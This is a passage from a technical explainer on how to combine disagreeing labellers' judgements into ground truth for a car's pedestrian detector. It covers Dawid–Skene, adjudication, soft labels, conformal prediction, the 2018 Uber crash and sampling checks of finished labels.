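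4. Repeat step 2 with these probabilities in place of the guesses, so that an item with a 70% chance of showing a pedestrian counts as 0.7 of a pedestrian. Continue until the numbers barely change.

Suppose three labellers say whether each of 1,000 crops (small cut-outs from street images) shows a pedestrian, and 200 do. A says "yes" to 95% of the pedestrians and 1% of the empty crops. B and C each say "yes" to 70% of the pedestrians and 20% of the empty crops. The supplier knows none of these figures and sees only the answers:

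| Who said "yes" | Crops | Majority vote | Chance of a pedestrian after one round | Chance at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 93 | Pedestrian | 99% | 99.7% |
| A and one other | 82 | Pedestrian | 90% | 97% |
| B and C | 37 | Pedestrian | 54% | 13% |
| Only A | 22 | None | 30% | 77% |
| Only B or only C | 258 | None | 5% | 2% |
| Nobody | 508 | None | 0.3% | 0.2% |

A's false alarm rate is 3% when measured against the majority vote, while B's and C's are each 16%. A's "yes" therefore counts for more in the next round, which changes some of the guesses and raises A's estimated accuracy further. By the end, the method has recovered everyone's true error rates, and its labels match A's on every crop. About 18 labels are wrong, compared with 57 under majority vote. With real data the estimates would be less exact, and the method can settle on a poor solution if it starts from poor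 guesses.

The calculation assumes that, given the true class, labellers make errors independently of each other. In the earlier example of 35 people, A and B left out five wheelchair users whom C marked. The method would give A and B perfect scores and count C's five marks as false alarms.

The method also assumes that a labeller finds all items in a class equally hard. In practice, everyone finds the man in daylight but most people miss the grey figure in the rain, so their misses coincide. The method then treats three "no" answers as independent evidence and overestimates the probability that the crop is empty. It also needs enough data on each labeller. If a labeller has seen only six pedestrians, the estimated detection rate is close to a guess.

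*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) describes two well-known extensions, GLAD and MACE. GLAD models each item's difficulty as well as each labeller's ability. MACE looks for spammers by assuming that labellers either give the right answer or produce noise. Neither can detect a misreading that most labellers share. In Kohli's experiment, Dawid–Skene and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even when given the correct answers.

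### Comparisons with plain voting

Dawid–Skene does best in simulations that match its assumptions. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated three, five or seven independent votes per item, and Dawid–Skene beat majority vote by six to seven percentage points. The lead fell to about three points without deliberately bad labellers and rose to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when labellers missed positives more often than they raised false alarms. That pattern of errors is also the more likely one when labelling pedestrians.

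*The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2025) identifies when a majority vote is the best rule for yes-or-no questions and equally skilled labellers. If the labellers' error rate is the same for both classes, no other rule gives fewer errors as long as that rate is lower than the rarer class's share of the items. If 2% of crops contain pedestrians, the labellers would have to be wrong less than 2% of the time for this result to apply.

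Purificato and colleagues also tested the methods on six public datasets. Dawid–Skene was more accurate than majority vote on one of them (94.0% against 90.5%) and far less accurate on the other five. On one of those five, a task with two equally common classes, it scored 50.2%, no better than random guessing, while majority vote scored 88.7%. That looks more like a failed run than a weakness of the method. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) cites better evidence for voting, from earlier studies in which majority vote beat Dawid–Skene with 10 to 20 fairly good labellers.

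The supplier can run both methods with little computation and look at the items where their results differ. For critical labels, the calculated probabilities are more useful for choosing which items to review than for deciding the final label.

### When one "yes" in three matters

Suppose 2% of 10,000 crops show a pedestrian. Each labeller says "yes" to 80% of the crops with a pedestrian (the sensitivity) and "no" to 98% of those without one (the specificity), and the labellers' errors are independent.

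Bayes' rule gives the chance that a crop with exactly one "yes" shows a pedestrian. For a crop with a pedestrian, the probability of exactly one "yes" is 3 × 0.8 × 0.2², or 9.6%, which gives about 19 of the 200 crops. For an empty crop, the probability is 3 × 0.02 × 0.98², or 5.8%, which gives about 565 of the 9,800. The chance of a pedestrian is therefore 19 out of 584, or 3.3%.

Majority vote discards all 584 crops. That is correct if the aim is to minimize wrong labels, since 97% of these crops are empty. But the resulting labels miss 10.4% of the people, including the pedestrians nobody marked, and the carmaker's limits are 2% for training and 0.2% for testing.

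The two mistakes have very different consequences, so the carmaker should weight them by cost. Suppose an expert review costs 1 unit, a box with no person in it costs 10, and a missing box costs 500. The expected cost of leaving a crop without a box is its chance of a pedestrian times 500, and the expected cost of drawing one is the chance that it is empty times 10:

| "Yes" answers | Crops | Chance of a pedestrian | Expected cost without a box | Expected cost with a box | Cheapest choice |
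|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,225 | 0.02% | 0.09 | 10 | No box |
| 1 | 584 | 3.3% | 16 | 9.7 | Review (1) |
| 2 | 88 | 87% | 435 | 1.3 | Review (1) |
| 3 | 102 | 99.9% | 500 | 0.01 | Box |

The exact cost of missing a pedestrian is unknown, but the decision about crops with a single "yes" does not require it. Review is the cheapest choice for these crops whenever a missing box costs more than about 30 reviews and a false box costs slightly more than one. For crops with two "yes" answers, the cost comparison is closer. However, accepting them without review would leave about 5.5% of the boxes with no person in them, and the carmaker allows 2% in training data.

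Reviewing both groups means sending 6.7% of the crops to experts. If the experts are always right, the labels then leave out only the 0.8% of people whom all three labellers missed.

*AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a similar rule for tumours on brain scans. A tumour counted if at least two of three physicians had marked it, and the three met to discuss any that only one had marked. The combined outline included every area that any of the physicians had outlined, to avoid losing part of a tumour.

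That method would be a poor choice for the carmaker's boxes. If the labellers' bottom edges scatter with a standard deviation of 2 pixels, the lowest of three is on average 1.7 pixels too low, and the carmaker allows an average offset of less than 1 pixel at 24 metres. Taking the median of the three labellers' values for each edge avoids this bias.

### How adjudication works

Adjudication is the settling of disagreement by discussion or by a senior judge. For the pedestrian detector, it could have five steps:

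1. **Independent first reading.** The labellers answer without seeing one another's labels.
2. **Blind second reading.** Disputed items go back to the same people, still without the others' answers, to remove simple slips.
3. **Discussion.** Labellers who still disagree see the others' answers and comments, without names, and point to the evidence and the rule they used.
4. **Senior decision.** If two rounds of discussion don't settle the matter, a senior reviewer who took no part decides. "Cannot tell" must be one of the options.
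5. **Written reasons.** The reviewer records the final label, the first answers, the rule and the reason.

Errors that all the labellers agree on never reach the adjudicators. The supplier should therefore mix some undisputed items in with the disputed ones, without marking them, which also keeps the adjudicators from assuming that every item is a hard case. For the automotive hazard assessments mentioned earlier, Wu and colleagues added a different safeguard by checking every set of risk ratings against the rules of ISO 26262 after a senior engineer had settled the disputes.

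Many developers of medical devices say little about how they established the ground truth. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* looked at 167 datasets used to test AI on eye images. Of these, 17% were labelled by one person, 26% by two, and 25% by three or more, while the number was not specified for the remaining 32%.

### Retinal scans before and after adjudication

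The best-known measurement of the effect of adjudication comes from diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists independently graded 1,813 usable photographs on a five-step scale from no disease to the most severe form. They then discussed every photograph they had graded differently until they agreed.

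The adjudicated labels showed moderate or worse disease in 210 images. Individual specialists had found between 74% and 82% of these at first reading, and their majority vote found 88%. The other 25 were found only in the discussion. Weighted kappa, which counts large differences more heavily, was 0.91 between the majority vote and the final labels, so a team that looked only at agreement might have skipped the discussion.

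Three general ophthalmologists graded the same images, and their majority vote differed from the adjudicated label on 193 of them. The most common reason (36%) was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. Another 20% involved image artefacts, such as dust on the lens that looked like disease. The same dust appears in many photographs, so these errors can be systematic.

Adjudication also changed the apparent quality of the models. Krause and colleagues measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a random diseased image a higher score than a random healthy one. For moderate or worse disease, the results were:

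| Reference standard | Original model | Same model, sharper images | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
| Adjudicated labels | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.986 |

The two weaker models scored better against the majority vote than against the adjudicated labels. For mild disease, sharper images raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 against the adjudicated labels, but the gain was below about 1% against the majority vote. A team using majority labels could have concluded that resolution hardly mattered.

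The researchers adjudicated only 0.22% of their development images and used them to tune the model. They credit this small set with much of the improvement, but they also changed the network, the resolution and the amount of training data, so the effect of the adjudicated labels alone is unclear. The comparison also favours the specialists, because they helped set the standard used to assess them.

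### Rank, repeatability and lost doubt

In a live discussion, a senior doctor's opinion may prevail because of rank. Online adjudication can hide people's names, and it seems to give results similar to meeting in person. *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (Ali, Basham and colleagues, 2019) compared four online panels with one that met in person, on 499 images. Each online panel's weighted kappa with the in-person panel was between 0.92 and 0.96. Panels that also graded individual signs of disease reached agreement in fewer rounds.

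Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, tested whether two panels would reach the same answer. Each panel assigned three radiologists to each of 1,100 chest X-rays, and the three discussed their disagreements through anonymous comments. Two rounds of discussion settled 88% of disagreements. For fluid in the lungs, agreement between the panels (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.30 under majority vote to 0.44 after adjudication, but for nodules it fell from 0.37 to 0.33.

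For fractures, by contrast, counting a fracture as present if any of the three readers saw it gave an alpha of 0.75, compared with 0.64 for majority vote and 0.74 for adjudication. Once one reader had pointed out a fracture, the others usually accepted it. The same is probably true of overlooked pedestrians, which is another reason to follow up a single "yes". The any-reader rule lowered agreement on lung opacities, where the readers could all see something but classified it differently.

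These figures measure repeatability, not accuracy, and even careful panels can contradict each other. In one case, both panels discussed a possible collapsed lung but reached opposite conclusions about whether it was there, a disagreement that one panel's label alone would not have shown.

Reviewers may recognise a senior colleague's style even when names are hidden. The carmaker can check whether they defer to that colleague by using the staged scenes, where it knows the correct answer. If the senior person's first answer prevails in 45 of 50 disputes but was right in only 30, the others are giving way too easily. The carmaker should also keep the first votes with the final label, because otherwise a 2–1 split looks the same as a unanimous answer.

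### How many labels to buy

The number of labels per crop should depend on the share of people the carmaker can accept missing. If each labeller independently misses 20% of people, the share missed by every labeller is 4% with two labellers, 0.8% with three and 0.16% with four. If every "yes" leads to a box or a review, three labels per crop meet the 2% limit for training and four meet the 0.2% limit for testing.

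Stopping after two "no" answers would miss 4% of all pedestrians, even though each label looks safe enough on its own. The chance that a crop with two "no" answers shows a pedestrian is only about one in 1,200, but nearly all crops are empty, so these small chances add up over a large number of crops.

The carmaker could collect labels one at a time, send a crop to adjudication as soon as two labellers disagree, and otherwise stop after three matching labels for training data or four for test data. This adaptive rule would save few labels, because most crops are empty and everyone agrees on them, so they still need all three or four labels.

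Varying the number of labels per crop by type of scene saves more. Suppose half of the test crops show open road in daylight and contain only 1% of the people. Using two labels for those crops and four for the rest would give an overall miss rate of 0.198% of people, just within the limit, with about a quarter fewer labels. The supplier would first have to label a large sample fully to confirm the 1%.

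All these numbers are valid only if labellers miss people independently. In that case, three such labellers would all overlook 16 of 2,000 people, and a fourth would find about 13 of those. If the fourth finds only two, there may be few people left to find, or all four labellers may be overlooking the same dim figures. Senior reviewers can find out which by checking a sample against the video and lidar recordings. If all labellers overlook the same 1% of people, adding labels will not meet the 0.2% limit, and the carmaker should spend the money on giving labellers better evidence.

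## Ambiguous cases and their effect on safety

Some disputes over labels remain even after senior reviewers have studied every recording. The carmaker must still decide how to label these items, and its decision can affect whether the car brakes.

### Three sources of ambiguity

A dark shape behind a bus shelter is ambiguous because the recordings don't show whether someone is standing there.

A child in a toy pedal car is ambiguous even though everyone can see the child, because the class boundary is unclear. The labelling guideline excludes people inside vehicles but doesn't specify whether a toy counts as a vehicle. Adding one sentence to the guideline would fix this.

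Labellers sometimes disagree even when they see the same thing and understand the rule. For example, two experienced drivers may watch a man waiting at the kerb and differ on whether a careful driver would slow down. A better camera or a longer guideline will not settle this difference of judgement.

Each source affects the finished system in its own way:

| Source | Training | Confidence scores | Test results | Decisions of the car |
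|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | Similar grey shapes appear with and without a box | Tend towards the middle | Some "misses" and "false alarms" only reflect labellers' guesses | The car has to act on a weak detection |
| Unclear class boundary | Similar people appear in different classes | Split between the classes | A mix-up counts as an error even if the car would brake for both classes | The predicted path can change whenever the class does |
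| Difference of judgement | The detector copies the most common view among the labellers | Reflect the share of labellers who hold a view | The score depends on whose labels are in the test set | The car follows one group's idea of caution |

A detector can miss a clearly visible person if it splits its confidence between two classes. Suppose labellers tag half of the people pushing bicycles as pedestrians and half as riders. The detector may then assign such a person a probability of 45% for pedestrian, 45% for rider and 10% for background. If it reports only classes above 50%, it reports nothing, even though it assigns a 90% probability to a person being there.

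Majority voting can have a similar effect when evidence is missing. If 40% of labellers would box a certain kind of dim figure, a majority vote of five independent labellers would box only 32% of such figures. The extra labels would cost the carmaker money and train its detector to ignore these figures.

### Five ways to record an unclear case

Suppose two of five labellers think a dark shape is a pedestrian. The carmaker can record this in several ways:

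| Method | What the label contains | What it loses | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | "No pedestrian" | All sign of doubt | Questions that a rule can settle |
| "Unknown" class | "Cannot tell" | Which answers were plausible | Sending items to a reviewer |
| Ignore region | An area that developers leave out of training or scoring | Any measure of how the detector performs there | Training images with shapes that nobody can identify |
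| Soft label | 40% pedestrian | How many people voted, and who | Training and checking confidence scores |
| Stored votes | Two "yes" and three "no", with labeller IDs | Nothing, but developers still have to combine the votes | Every item with more than one labeller |

Stored votes are the best default because developers can derive any of the other labels from them later. Labellers should also record why they were unsure, for example "too dark" or "no rule". Otherwise developers can't distinguish a 40% label for a dim shape, which needs better evidence, from a 40% label for the child in the pedal car, which needs a decision about the guideline.

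An "unknown" answer is useful only if someone acts on it. In their route-comparison study, Sun and colleagues excluded scenarios marked "Not Sure" when comparing labellers, which probably made agreement look higher than it was across all scenarios. In the final evaluation, human reviewers decided the cases that had no clear answer.

Developers have similar options for outlines. *A Survey on Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2022) describes how they merge several experts' outlines by keeping the pixels marked by at least one expert, by most experts or by all of them. They can also keep the share of experts who marked each pixel, or use a score that penalises errors less where the experts disagree. Such a score is a fairer test of the model, but it gives the least weight to the disputed edge, which may be the part a surgeon most needs to know about.

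### People whom the test leaves out

If nobody can tell whether a shape is a person, it makes sense to mark it as an ignore region so that a detection there doesn't count as a false alarm. But this is risky because ignore regions also remove real people from the miss rate.

Suppose a test set shows 10,000 pedestrians, and labellers put 1,000 unclear ones in ignore regions. The detector misses 90 of the 9,000 clear pedestrians (1%) and 200 of the 1,000 unclear ones (20%). The developers report a miss rate of 1%, because the test covers only the clear pedestrians. On the road, the detector would miss 290 out of 10,000, or 2.9%. If the carmaker's limit is 2%, the detector passes a test it should fail.

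If *u* is the share of people who are unclear, and the detector misses a share *m* of the clear people and *k* of the unclear ones, the true miss rate is

(1 − *u*) × *m* + *u* × *k*.

A developer who excludes the unclear people doesn't know *k*, the share of them that the detector misses. If unclear people make up 10% of the total (*u*) and the detector misses 1% of the clear ones (*m*), its true miss rate could be anywhere between 0.9% and 10.9%. To keep that rate within 2%, the detector could miss at most 11% of the unclear people.

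Under this rule, a supplier that has to meet a target will also be tempted to label more and more people as unclear. If labellers move another 200 people into ignore regions, and 40 of the 90 recorded misses are among them, the reported miss rate falls to 0.57% (50 out of 8,800) even though the detector hasn't changed.

Exclusions can shrink a medical test set drastically. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) started with 716 cases that three dermatologists had reviewed and kept the 318 (44%) whose images all three considered good enough to grade. This removed 398 cases that at least one dermatologist could not grade, although patients will keep sending photographs like these. The researchers then dropped another 240 cases because they couldn't cleanly reconstruct the three separate sets of diagnoses from the public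 data, which left 78. The dermatologists had given those 78 more diagnoses per case, with lower confidence, than the 240, so the second exclusion seems to have removed easier cases.

The driverless train requirements by Schnitzer and colleagues have the same weakness, because they let developers exclude images with doubtful labels instead of correcting them. Exclusion takes less work, but it may remove exactly the scenes in which the track is hard to see.

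For the test set, the carmaker should first use lidar and later frames to identify which unclear shapes were people, then score the detector on those people separately. If 20 shapes in a set of 10,000 people remain unresolved, it can count all 20 as missed people. This adds at most 0.2 percentage points to the miss rate, which is acceptable because the rate then leaves nobody out. Staged night scenes on the test track can supply more hard cases.

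### Training and testing with soft labels

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) made a well-known case for soft labels. They had about 50 people classify each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and trained networks on the shares of votes. They concluded that *human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, which is also the paper's title.

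In ordinary training, the penalty for each prediction is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the labelled class. With a soft label of 40% pedestrian, the penalty becomes −0.4 × ln(*p*) − 0.6 × ln(1 − *p*), where *p* is now the probability the model gave to "pedestrian". This penalty is smallest when *p* is 40%, so training pushes the model towards uncertain predictions where people were uncertain.

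Testing against single labels can undo this. Suppose 60% of experts think a mole is malignant, and one model gives a probability of 60% while another gives 99%. Measured against the majority label, "malignant", their penalties (log loss) are 0.51 and 0.01, so the overconfident model looks far better. Measured against all the experts' votes, their average penalties are 0.67 and 1.85, so the first model looks better. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) calls this a hidden selection bias. It adds that laboratory examination of the tissue doesn't always settle the matter, because agreement on those examinations is only moderate in dermatology.

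If experts split evenly on a yes-or-no question, another expert will match the recorded answer half of the time, which is the same accuracy as tossing a coin. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) concludes that when the correct answers are very uncertain, a test may not distinguish an expert from a random labeller.

But a share of votes isn't always a sensible probability, because some votes come from labellers who misread a rule. The carmaker should therefore correct the guideline and the mistaken votes before turning votes into soft labels.

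### Skin conditions without a single correct answer

People rarely disagree about the images in CIFAR-10, but skin photographs are much harder to agree on. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) studied a dataset with 419 possible conditions. Several dermatologists had given a differential diagnosis for each case, a list of possible conditions usually ordered by likelihood.

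Developers previously combined these lists with a points system. A condition got one point for first place on a list, half a point for second and a third of a point for third, and tied conditions shared the points. The condition with the highest total counted as the correct answer.

In one case, six dermatologists examined the same growth. When their diagnoses were scored, hemangioma, a usually harmless growth of blood vessels, got about 33% of the points and melanoma, a dangerous cancer, got about 27%. An ordinary test would therefore treat hemangioma as the correct diagnosis, although five of the six dermatologists had listed melanoma.

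Stutz and colleagues treat such weights as estimates instead of facts. A simpler example shows why. The soft label for "pedestrian" is 67% whether two of three labellers choose it or 20 of 30 do. If every possible split of opinion among all labellers was equally likely beforehand, the chance that most labellers would actually say "no pedestrian" is 31% with three votes but only 3.5% with 30. The larger panel makes the majority opinion much clearer, but a third of its members still disagree with it.

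Their method, statistical aggregation, works as follows:

1. Fit a statistical model to the dermatologists' lists. It gives a range of plausible weights for the conditions in each case.
2. Draw 1,000 sets of weights from that range.
3. Score the classifier against each set, then average the scores and see how much they vary.

A setting called reliability controls how much weight the method gives the dermatologists' judgments. If that weight is unlimited, all the draws are the same and the result is an ordinary test. Nobody knows the right setting, so the researchers tried a range of values with two statistical models.

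For the growth described above, one classifier's top three answers included hemangioma but not melanoma, which an ordinary test would count as correct. Under the two statistical models, that classifier's answers included the most likely condition in only 70% and 52% of the draws. Another classifier listed both conditions and scored 100% and 99%.

The top diagnosis was clearly uncertain in at least a quarter of cases in the dataset. One classifier's accuracy varied by up to 4 percentage points between the best and worst draws. The ordinary test typically overestimated performance. When Stutz and colleagues also required the classifiers to get the second and third most likely conditions right, scores fell sharply and the ranking of the four classifiers changed. A developer's choice of model could therefore depend on how the test handles uncertainty.

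Grouping the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk reduced the uncertainty but left many cases unclear. Uncertainty about which cases are high-risk affects the accuracy figure that developers like to report for that group.

Two dermatologists then discussed some of the most disputed cases with the researchers and attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images, and only a little to mistakes. The exercise was informal, but it suggests that more careful labelling would not have removed most of the doubt.

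### Lists of answers with guaranteed coverage

A classifier can indicate uncertainty by returning several answers, and conformal prediction is a method for deciding how many. Suppose a developer wants lists that contain the correct answer 90% of the time and has 999 labelled calibration cases that were not used to train the classifier. The developer records the classifier's confidence in the correct answer for each case, sorts these values and takes the 100th smallest as a threshold. For a new case, the list contains every answer whose confidence is at or above the threshold. If new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases, the lists will contain the correct answer at least 90% of the time on average, even if the classifier is poor, though a poor classifier will need longer lists.

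The guarantee depends on what counts as correct. If experts split 60 to 40 on every case, a list with only the majority answer is always right by the majority label but covers 60% of expert opinion. Stutz, Roy and colleagues measured this gap on the skin dataset in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023). With majority-style labels and a target of 73%, the lists covered only 62% of expert opinion. The lists left out some serious conditions that experts had listed, including melanoma.

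The researchers' solution, Monte Carlo conformal prediction, uses the soft labels. For each calibration case, the program draws ten labels at random in proportion to the experts' weights, so a condition with a weight of 30% appears about three times. It then uses all of these labels to set the threshold. Average coverage rose to the target of 73%, but the average list grew from 2.66 conditions to 4.57. Longer lists are a drawback because a patient who receives five possible diagnoses may be more confused than one who receives two.

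The mathematical guarantee is also weaker than the measured result. If the permitted share of failures is *α*, drawing several labels per case guarantees coverage of only 1 − 2*α*. With a target of 73%, *α* is 27% and the guarantee is 46%. A second version brings the guarantee close to the target by setting aside some calibration cases for a correction. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) offers another approach to cases with several expert labels.

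All of these guarantees are averages, so coverage could be 95% by day and 40% at night and still meet a target in between. They are also defined relative to expert opinion, which *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2024) describes as the best anyone can hope for when the truth is unavailable. If the experts share a mistake, the lists can reach full coverage and still be wrong.

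The carmaker could use such lists for objects its detector has already found. If the list is "pedestrian or rider", the car should prepare to brake for either. The method won't find a person the detector has missed. A target near 73% would also be much too low for an emergency brake.

### Whether to fix one truth or keep the disagreement

Engineers who want a single label for each item have a strong argument when labelling pedestrians. Whether a person was standing behind the bus shelter is a matter of fact, and a car can hit that person whatever the labellers thought. Keeping every vote can also make mistakes look like legitimate disagreement. If two labellers vote that a wheelchair user is not a pedestrian, they are wrong, even if the dataset records their votes as a minority opinion.

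Those who want to keep the disagreement point out that a single label often implies more certainty than anyone has. In medicine, establishing a patient's condition may require invasive and expensive tests, so the test set's reference labels are summaries of opinions. Discarding the minority view hides this uncertainty and, as the dermatology results show, can make a model look better than it is.

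Both sides are right about different kinds of ambiguity. An unclear class boundary needs one answer, and the carmaker can choose it because a class is a convention. When evidence is missing, there is one true answer, but if nobody can find it, a probability is a more accurate record than a single label. When labellers judge a case differently, the carmaker should keep their votes and make a named person responsible for deciding which view the car follows.

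The carmaker can decide when the car should brake by weighing how bad each possible mistake is. If hitting a person is 19 times as bad as braking unnecessarily, the car should brake whenever the chance that a person is ahead is above 5%. Labelling by majority vote in effect sets this threshold at 50%, which makes sense only if both mistakes are equally bad. It is better to keep the uncertainty in the labels and set the threshold later, when the harm from each mistake can be weighed.

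### The 2018 Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software did in the seconds before the crash. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) when its sensors first detected her.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path or action |
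|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary and partly in the car's lane, so the car plans to steer around it |
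| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, but the software suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alert sounds as the car plans to slow down gradually |

The software normally predicted an object's path from its class and its earlier positions. Each time the class changed, it discarded those positions and treated the woman as a new object, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road. It predicted no direction for objects in the class "other" and treated them as stationary. Using an unknown class can be cautious, but here it led the software to treat a moving person as a fixed obstacle.

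The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it was not designed to predict from that classification alone that someone would cross away from a crosswalk. It also had to observe the pedestrian's movement, and the classification had to stay the same for long enough.

By the time Uber's software recognised the danger, avoiding a collision would have required braking harder than its limit of 7 metres per second squared. Uber had programmed a one-second delay for such emergencies because it feared false alarms. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash, not just to reduce the force of the impact.

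The NTSB's findings concern, among other things, an operator who was looking down at a phone, Uber's poor safety culture, the braking design, and the decision to switch off the Volvo's own emergency brake. The NTSB did not blame the labels, but the crash is still relevant to labelling because a person pushing a bicycle falls on the boundary between classes, and the system was designed to discard information about an object when its class changed. Better labels might have made the classification more stable, but nothing in the investigation shows that they would have prevented the crash.

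Uber later changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, allowed for people crossing anywhere, and could brake hard without the delay. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a simulation of the new version using the sensor data from the crash. The new version classified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the time of impact. Uber ran the simulation itself, and because the new version included other changes, the result doesn't show how much keeping the earlier positions helped.

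### Designing for cases that stay unclear

The simplest response is to merge classes that call for the same action. If the carmaker's system adds the 45% for "pedestrian" to the 45% for "rider", it gets a 90% chance of a person and can brake. It can keep the separate classes for predicting movement, as long as it also keeps each object's earlier positions and allows for the most dangerous plausible path. The drawback is more unnecessary braking, for example when the car prepares for a cyclist's speed but the person is walking.

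A labelling policy that merges classes has to group them by hazard. For example, a tool that classifies skin conditions could combine all those that need an urgent appointment, but adding harmless conditions to that class would send too many people to the doctor.

The carmaker also needs calibrated confidence scores, so that about 30 of every 100 detections scored at 30% are real people. It has to check calibration separately for unclear cases. Suppose the scores are accurate by day, but at night 60 of every 100 detections scored at 30% are people. A car that brakes only for scores above 40% would then not brake for these night-time detections, even though most of them are people.

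If the detector can't deal with some conditions, the carmaker can limit when and how fast the car drives itself. With the braking figures used earlier, the car needs 19 metres to stop from 50 km/h but 8.5 metres from 30 km/h. If the detector reliably recognises dark figures only within 12 metres, the car can stop in time from 30 km/h but not from 50 km/h. Uber had allowed testing at up to 45 mph in any light, but when it resumed tests on public roads in December 2018, it used a one-mile loop with a 25 mph limit.

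A person can decide ambiguous cases when there is time. For example, a radiologist can look again at a scan that the software flags as unclear. But if a quarter of the 400 photographs a clinic receives each week are uncertain, someone has to review 100 of them, and the clinic needs to employ that person before it installs the tool.

An emergency brake has no time to wait for a driver to resolve an unclear case. At 50 km/h, a car travels 14 metres in the second it might take a driver to look up. In the Tempe crash, the operator had been looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The software gave no alert when it began to suppress braking, and alerted the operator only 0.2 seconds before impact. A carmaker that plans to hand unclear cases to the driver must do so early enough for an inattentive driver to respond, and the car should be slowing down while it waits.

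## Checking finished labels by sampling and by search

When the contractor delivers a batch of finished labels, the carmaker has to find out whether they meet the limits it derived from its hazard analysis. Reviewers can check a random sample to estimate the error rate of the whole batch, but this leaves most of the errors uncorrected. They can correct many errors in a day if a program first searches the batch for suspicious labels, but they won't know how many errors remain. For example, if the program flags 500 labels and 250 turn out to be wrong, the error rate is 50% among the flagged labels but unknown among the rest.

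### Random and stratified samples

Reviewers should use a random-number generator to draw a random sample, in which every image in the batch has the same chance of selection. A reviewer who picks images by eye will tend to choose clear ones, and one who opens the first 200 files may see the work of only two or three labellers.

In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) recommend sampling whole images instead of single boxes, because errors in the same image are related. A labeller who overlooks one person in a dark street is likely to overlook the next. If reviewers check 3,000 people in images of ten people each, and errors within an image have a correlation of 0.1, the formula for correlated votes shows that the sample gives as much information as about 1,580 independent people. Images with fewer people, from many different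 drives, would give the carmaker more information for the same work.

A stratified sample consists of separate random samples from different parts of the batch. Suppose the batch shows 9,000 people by day and 1,000 at night, and reviewers check 500 from each part. They find 2 errors by day (0.4%) and 20 at night (4%). To get the overall rate, the carmaker weights each rate by its part's share of the batch: 0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 4% = 0.76%. Dividing 22 errors by 1,000 checks would give 2.2%, which is too high because people at night make up half the sample but only a tenth of the batch. An unstratified sample of 1,000 would have included only about 100 people at night, too few to measure the night error rate well.

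### What a clean sample shows

A batch may still contain errors even if a random sample of 300 labels has none. When the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent checks find no errors is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small rates the limit is about 3/*n*. Finding no errors in 300 labels therefore gives an upper limit of about 1%. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of labels have a critical error, reviewers must check about 3,000 labels and find no critical errors.

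Each error the reviewers find raises the limit and so the number of checks needed:

| Errors found | 95% upper limit | Checks needed to show less than 0.1% | Checks needed to show less than 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 4,750 | 2,400 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 6,300 | 3,150 |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | 7,800 | 3,900 |

The carmaker has to choose a row before the review starts. If it plans 1,500 checks, finds an error and then extends the sample to 2,400, a bad batch gets a second chance to pass, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

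The smallest sample is also the hardest to pass. If a batch has a true error rate of 0.1%, half the carmaker's limit for missing boxes in test images, it has a 22% chance of passing 1,500 checks with no errors allowed. Its chance is 45% with 3,900 checks and up to three errors allowed.

Klie and colleagues strongly advise against using a common textbook shortcut, based on the normal distribution, when error rates are low. If reviewers find no errors in the sample, the shortcut gives an error rate of zero with a margin of zero, however few labels they checked. Klie and colleagues recommend exact limits that also account for the size of the batch, which slightly reduces the number of checks needed when the sample is a large part of the batch. For example, showing that fewer than 20 of 10,000 people lack a box takes about 1,390 checks with no errors found, instead of 1,500.

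### Accepting or rejecting a batch

The carmaker often needs only to decide whether to accept a batch, not to estimate its error rate. It can do this with acceptance sampling, which the US military once used to check deliveries of equipment. A simple plan is to inspect 200 labels and accept the batch if at most 3 are wrong.

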